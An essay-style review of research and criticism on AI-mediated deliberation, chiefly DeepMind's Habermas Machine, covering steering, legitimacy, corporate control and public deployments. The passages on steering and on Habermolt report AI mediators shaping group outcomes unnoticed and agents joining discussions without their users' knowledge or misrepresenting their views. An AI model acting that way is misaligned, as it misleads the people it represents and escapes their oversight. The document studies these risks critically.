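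The transcripts suggest how the facilitators influenced the groups. When repeating the divisions that participants had proposed, the facilitators sometimes emphasised an unusual one, which the group could then use as a reference point. A facilitator can therefore steer people without favouring any charity, just by choosing what to repeat. This analysis was not one of the planned main tests, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the result (P < 0.001), even allowing for 18 comparisons across nine charities and two facilitators.

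Users of the Habermas Machine, by contrast, don't talk to one another, and voting on its statements gives them some protection. But the machine also restates people's views and selects which ones to emphasise, so the same mechanism could operate in it. A similar experiment could measure this by assigning different mediators to groups with the same opinions.

A change in a group's decision can also be an improvement. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that groups choosing among candidates picked the correct one 56.5% of the time with an AI facilitator and 32.6% without. Nobody can check a group's view on the voting age against a correct answer, so it is harder to tell whether a mediator has helped the group or steered it.

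### Trust in a neutral machine

In his BLOG@CACM post, Sætra warns that participants who see the machine as an objective arbiter may examine its statements less critically. This could make them less likely to notice steering. He recommends testing whether people judge identical statements differently depending on whether they believe a machine or a human wrote them. The outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but a statement can reflect nobody's personal opinion and still emphasise one side's concerns.

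Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science*, argue that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of the system's design. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their point that different voting procedures can produce very different choices from the same inputs. In the earlier example, three rules picked three different winners from statements X, Y and Z. Cohen and Kugelberg add that changing the model's parameters would also "shift which statements are selected as most representative". Participants who think the machine simply finds their shared view may not realise that its designers chose the voting procedure and parameters. Cohen and Kugelberg call for research into how such perceptions affect the outcome.

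The designers do not appear to have published a direct reply. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they present the choice of voting rule as an advantage because an explicit rule can be inspected and adjusted. They worry mainly that people will reject a fair result because an algorithm produced it, and they recommend clear explanations of how the system works. Such explanations could also help people who trust the system too much, if they describe the choices behind a statement rather than merely reassure.

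Sætra's complaint that respect went unmeasured also covers trust and empathy between participants. A later paper, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), reports that the negative emotion in people's messages fell after an AI mediator intervened, but not significantly after a human one did. Disputes ended in impasse 47.3% of the time with the AI, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.3% with no mediator. With only 55 disputes in the AI group and 50 in the human group, the difference between those two rates could easily be due to chance. Calmer messages also do not show that people respect each other more.

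Participants in the 2024 experiments felt that they had influence and, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is evidence against open pressure, but it cannot rule out steering, which people by definition do not notice.

The charity experiment shows that participants' impressions of a discussion can differ from what happens in it. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But when Parisi and colleagues counted messages, they found that participation was no more equal than before and that people wrote slightly less. Participants also reported more trust in the process when the facilitators shifted the money.

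## Evidence from institutions: legitimacy, accountability and corporate control

Most deliberative democrats consider a decision legitimate if the people it binds have authorised the process behind it and remain free to challenge the result. For them, even well-founded trust in a mediator would not be enough to make its statements legitimate. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity holds that democracy's legitimacy ultimately comes from "popular authorisation", not from the quality of its decisions.

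Suppose a city council adopts a group statement on rents that nine out of ten participants endorsed. A tenant who did not take part can still ask who chose the question, who selected the participants and why the council relied on this software, and the council cannot answer these questions by citing the high level of endorsement.

### Who chooses the questions

In DeepMind's experiments, a language model wrote the "potentially divisive" questions, based on examples the researchers gave it. They then removed any they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies.

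Palomo Hernández objects to both steps. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that only the members of a democratic association should decide what goes on its agenda. In the experiments, a model and its designers set the agenda. Their example questions included whether reading horoscopes is good for people and whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, a wording that may suggest these taxes have already risen a lot. He also points out that the designers could have included a question about regulating large technology companies.

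A model that extrapolates from past disputes may also miss questions that nobody currently disputes. A list of Britain's divisive questions in 1750 is unlikely to have led anyone to ask whether women should vote. The published papers do not define "extremist" or "offensive", the terms used in the filtering. Palomo Hernández says this breaks the rule of reflexivity, which holds that everything in a democracy is open to challenge, including the procedure itself.

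He concedes that writing the questions was not strictly part of the Habermas Machine, and that participants could use it on topics they had chosen themselves. This answers most of the objection about the agenda. Researchers have to pick their questions, and governments often set the question for assemblies run by people. But choosing the topic does not give participants control over the procedure. A participant who thinks the voting age is the wrong thing to discuss can say so in the opinion she submits, but she cannot change the voting rule or persuade the group to stop rating statements and talk.

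Zaghouani proposes giving participants some of this control. In his design, software scores each draft statement s as

αE(s) + βC(s) + γD(s) − δR(s).

E is predicted endorsement, C is how well the draft covers the main clusters of opinion, and D is how well it covers minority clusters. R, which he calls "erasure", is how far it leaves out important criticisms. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. Two invented drafts show how much depends on them:

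| Draft | E | C | D | R | Score with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

P wins if endorsement dominates, and Q wins if all four count equally. Facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree beforehand on acceptable ranges for the weights and sign them as a "deliberation constitution". Participants would then have a say in what the machine is for, although the list of four measures would still come from the designer.

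### The European Citizens' Panels

Palomo Hernández, writing with Alvaro Oleart, extends the criticism from the Habermas Machine to the institutions that might use it. Their evidence comes from the European Citizens' Panels, in which the European Commission asks randomly selected citizens for policy recommendations.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández observed and assisted at a panel on virtual worlds in early 2023. At the first session, an artist appeared as an avatar and presented virtual reality as a space where people can be truly equal. For the second, the organisers gave participants goggles to meet in a virtual version of the Commission. Oleart and Palomo Hernández report that this added nothing to the discussion and created obstacles for older people and those less used to technology. Most of the session took place by ordinary video call, with little interaction. They considered the final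 recommendations very friendly to business.

At another 2023 panel, on studying and training abroad, organisers used the image generator DALL-E to create faces for imaginary people the policy might help. Several were women of colour, a group largely missing from the panel.

The panels did not use the Habermas Machine, so these observations cannot show how it affects participants or what statements it would produce. Nor can they show that technology caused the business-friendly recommendations, since there was no similar panel without it for comparison. They do show that an institution can adopt a tool for its novelty without addressing who is in the room. They also show that staff already do a lot of work out of participants' sight. Facilitators summarised and categorised what people said, and the organisers combined the groups' proposals into the final list for a vote. A machine that drafts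 statements would therefore replace work that participants already do not fully control.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández base their case against the Habermas Machine itself on its published design. They call it "deliberation without citizens" because people supply opinions and ratings while the machine does the rest. They overstate this slightly in writing that participants only rank statements, since participants also write critiques. They argue more broadly that the real problems with minipublics are that they keep political conflict out and treat citizens as separate individuals, while advocates of such tools treat the problems as technical ones, such as cost, speed and size. They think a machine that lets a million people take part one at a time would make both problems worse, because it would bypass the parties, trade unions and social movements through which people without much individual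 power can act together.

### Lasting publics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a related argument but are more hopeful about the machine. They think research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on the image of disinterested strangers reasoning together for a short time. In their account, people mostly form political views as members of groups, and democracy survives because the losers expect another chance to win. Lasting groups give people a reason to bargain and to honour the bargain. They call such groups "publics", following the philosopher John Dewey.

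Farrell and Han give the example of ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare workers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the ruling angered the coalition's progressive Christians, while many of its Muslim members supported it. The coalition held together after difficult discussions, and in 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation. Farrell and Han credit years of regular meetings in which leaders had practised negotiating their differences. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did not get this practice, since they wrote privately for an hour in groups with four strangers.

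Another example is the rewriting of the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. According to Farrell and Han, doctors, patients and donor families argued over the rules for a decade, and the arguing turned them into a community that could accept a compromise. The designers of the Habermas Machine open their 2025 essay with the same case, admiring the result and saying its only serious limitation was that it took 20 years. Whether a faster process would have been better depends on whether people accepted the new rules for their content or because they had argued over them for so long. The case cannot show which, because nobody tried a faster process.

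Both examples are successes, but Farrell and Han acknowledge that strong civic groups can also damage democracy, as they did in Weimar Germany. They call the Habermas Machine "genuinely new" and suggest it might help an existing coalition find its common purposes. The designers discuss similar uses in their essay, including in neighbourhood associations, university governance and the drafting of party platforms. Oleart and Palomo Hernández's charge that the machine bypasses collective organisations therefore applies to its use with random samples of citizens, but is much weaker if a union branch decides to use the machine to draft its own demands.

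### The case for scale

Defenders of AI-assisted deliberation reply that small assemblies leave almost everyone out. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed using AI to run online deliberation among very large numbers of people, or to run so many rotating minipublics that a large share of the population eventually serves in one. She accepts that this gives up the ideal of everyone joining a single discussion and would "settle for an approximation".

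Minipublics face a problem of legitimacy because their members often change their minds, and people outside may then no longer feel that the minipublic represents them, as the philosopher Cristina Lafont has argued. One answer is that the results show what the whole public would think under good conditions. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, and his colleagues think it would be better still to let the rest of the public deliberate too, which would require a cheap substitute for thousands of human moderators.

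In a 2021 test of moderating software, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy by video in 104 small groups. The software managed a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted people who had said little. It also asked each group whether it had covered the arguments for and against a proposal. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions. Republicans moved towards supporting serious action on greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear plants. A separate group of 661 people answered essentially the same questions without deliberating, a comparison that DeepMind's virtual assembly lacked.

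Like the Stanford study that the machine's designers cite, this evidence supports software that assists direct discussion, not the Habermas Machine. Oleart and Palomo Hernández would add that creating more such groups does little to connect them with the wider public sphere.

Landemore shares some of the critics' worries about who would build these systems. She advised OpenAI in 2023 on a programme to gather public input on AI, but in 2024 she told an interviewer that technology companies were a large part of the problem and that their incentives were "completely misaligned with the common good".

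### Corporate control

Palomo Hernández argues that Google cares about deliberative democracy because a machine that helps people agree makes AI look benign. If the public sees less risk in AI, it will demand less regulation, which suits the company. He therefore regards the research papers as partly marketing. He also quotes Habermas's 2022 article, which blames the market power of large internet corporations for disrupting the public sphere and warns of their "libertarian grimace". By that account, a company that contributed to the disruption is now offering to repair it with a machine named after Habermas.

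The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but Palomo Hernández offers no direct evidence for it, such as internal documents or interviews. A commercial motive would not make the experimental results false. DeepMind researchers also published the unflattering results of the charity experiment.

His argument about control does not depend on anyone's motives. DeepMind's researchers decided that the machine should seek endorsement, chose the voting rule and selected the people whose judgements trained it. These people were 2,110 UK residents from a crowdsourcing platform, and those over 65 were under-represented. The company did not open these decisions to the wider public, so even if the researchers meant well, citizens had no means of changing them.

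Public bodies may be poorly placed to control AI deliberation tools on citizens' behalf. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes a common pattern in which an institution with few technical staff writes a loose specification, the vendor interprets it generously, and the institution waives or barely uses its right to audit the software. No international standard exists for these tools, and a vendor can change its algorithm or withdraw the product. Weinberg compares this to privatising election infrastructure, but with far less regulatory scrutiny.

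Google has a commercial interest in these institutions. Axios' *Google revamps AI playbook for mayors* (2026) describes the company's AI guide for local leaders as "customer acquisition", because whoever helps cities adopt AI could secure years of contracts. The guide covers AI in general, so it is evidence of Google's incentive but not of a plan to sell the Habermas Machine.

The machine's designers respond that its statements are only proposals, that it should be part of a larger process, and that participants could correct the reward model's predictions. They have also released their data and code.

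The released data let outsiders check the published findings, but would not show how a company had trained a later version. Correcting a prediction gives a participant some control over how the machine represents her, but none over its goal. The right to reject a statement is the strongest of these safeguards if the right people hold it. If five participants can reject a draft but the council alone decides what to do with it, the tenant outside the group is no better protected.

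The designers' essay leaves open who should train and deploy such a system, though it mentions that people could build a version from general-purpose chatbots, which would reduce dependence on DeepMind. But in the experiments, the small, specially trained reward model predicted people's rankings better than a large general one. A public body that wanted the specially trained version would need its own training data or a supplier that had some.

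As a remedy, Weinberg proposes spending public money on open-source platforms and on staff who can audit algorithms before a contract comes up for renewal. He would also bar any summarising tool that independent tests show protects dissenting views less well than human summarisers do. Zaghouani would require the whole group to ratify the final text in a vote with a minimum turnout, and would let a fifth of the active participants force a reconsideration. He thinks nobody should deploy such a system where participants have no real influence on the outcome. He also warns that institutions could adopt the design's features just for show.

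DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* offers public bodies a different test, which is whether a tool leaves people better or worse at deliberating once they stop using it. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, sees little harm in automating translation or scheduling, but objects to automating the work of making sense of what everyone has said, because people learn to deliberate by doing it. The Habermas Machine does much of this work for participants, although they still have to judge and criticise the result.

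### Tools in public use

Neither Google nor any public body appears to have deployed the Habermas Machine, but Google has supplied a related tool for a real consultation. In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents what the area around Bowling Green should become over the next 25 years. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas*, residents posted 3,940 ideas on Polis and cast more than a million votes on them. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the ideas by theme, measured how much agreement each attracted and generated a report.

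The numbers support the argument for scale. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting might draw 23 people, most of them unhappy. The design also avoids some objections to the Habermas Machine, because residents proposed the ideas, could read one another's and voted on them directly. The AI summarised the votes and did not try to write a text that everyone would endorse. But voting on short ideas is not an exchange of reasons, and the participants were self-selected, so they may not have been typical of the county.

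Google also used the consultation as advertising. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* presents it as a customer success, reporting that it saved 28 days of work and that 83% of surveyed residents believe the AI report will lead to a better plan. That figure measures confidence in the report, not whether the county acted on it. The page fits Palomo Hernández's claim that democratic uses of AI are good for Google's image, and shows that they can also help sell its products. Jigsaw has since gone further, using a chatbot to hold a "national conversation" among 2,400 people, according to *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025).

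The Habermas Machine's closest descendant in public use is *Habermolt*, a website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Michiel Bakker, who helped design the Habermas Machine, also helped create Habermolt, but none of Habermolt's authors lists Google as an employer. Each agent interviews its user, writes opinions and ranks statements, and the Schulze method uses the rankings to pick a winning statement. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

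Habermolt gives users more rights to make corrections than the Habermas Machine does. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. But they first have to notice that something is wrong, and an agent may join discussions its user has never heard of. The site sends each user a weekly email about one of their agent's recent actions, prioritizing actions most likely to misrepresent the user.

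The opinions that agents wrote from memory needed a lot of correction. They resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity score of 0.745 compared with 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of the agents had substantial notes on their users.
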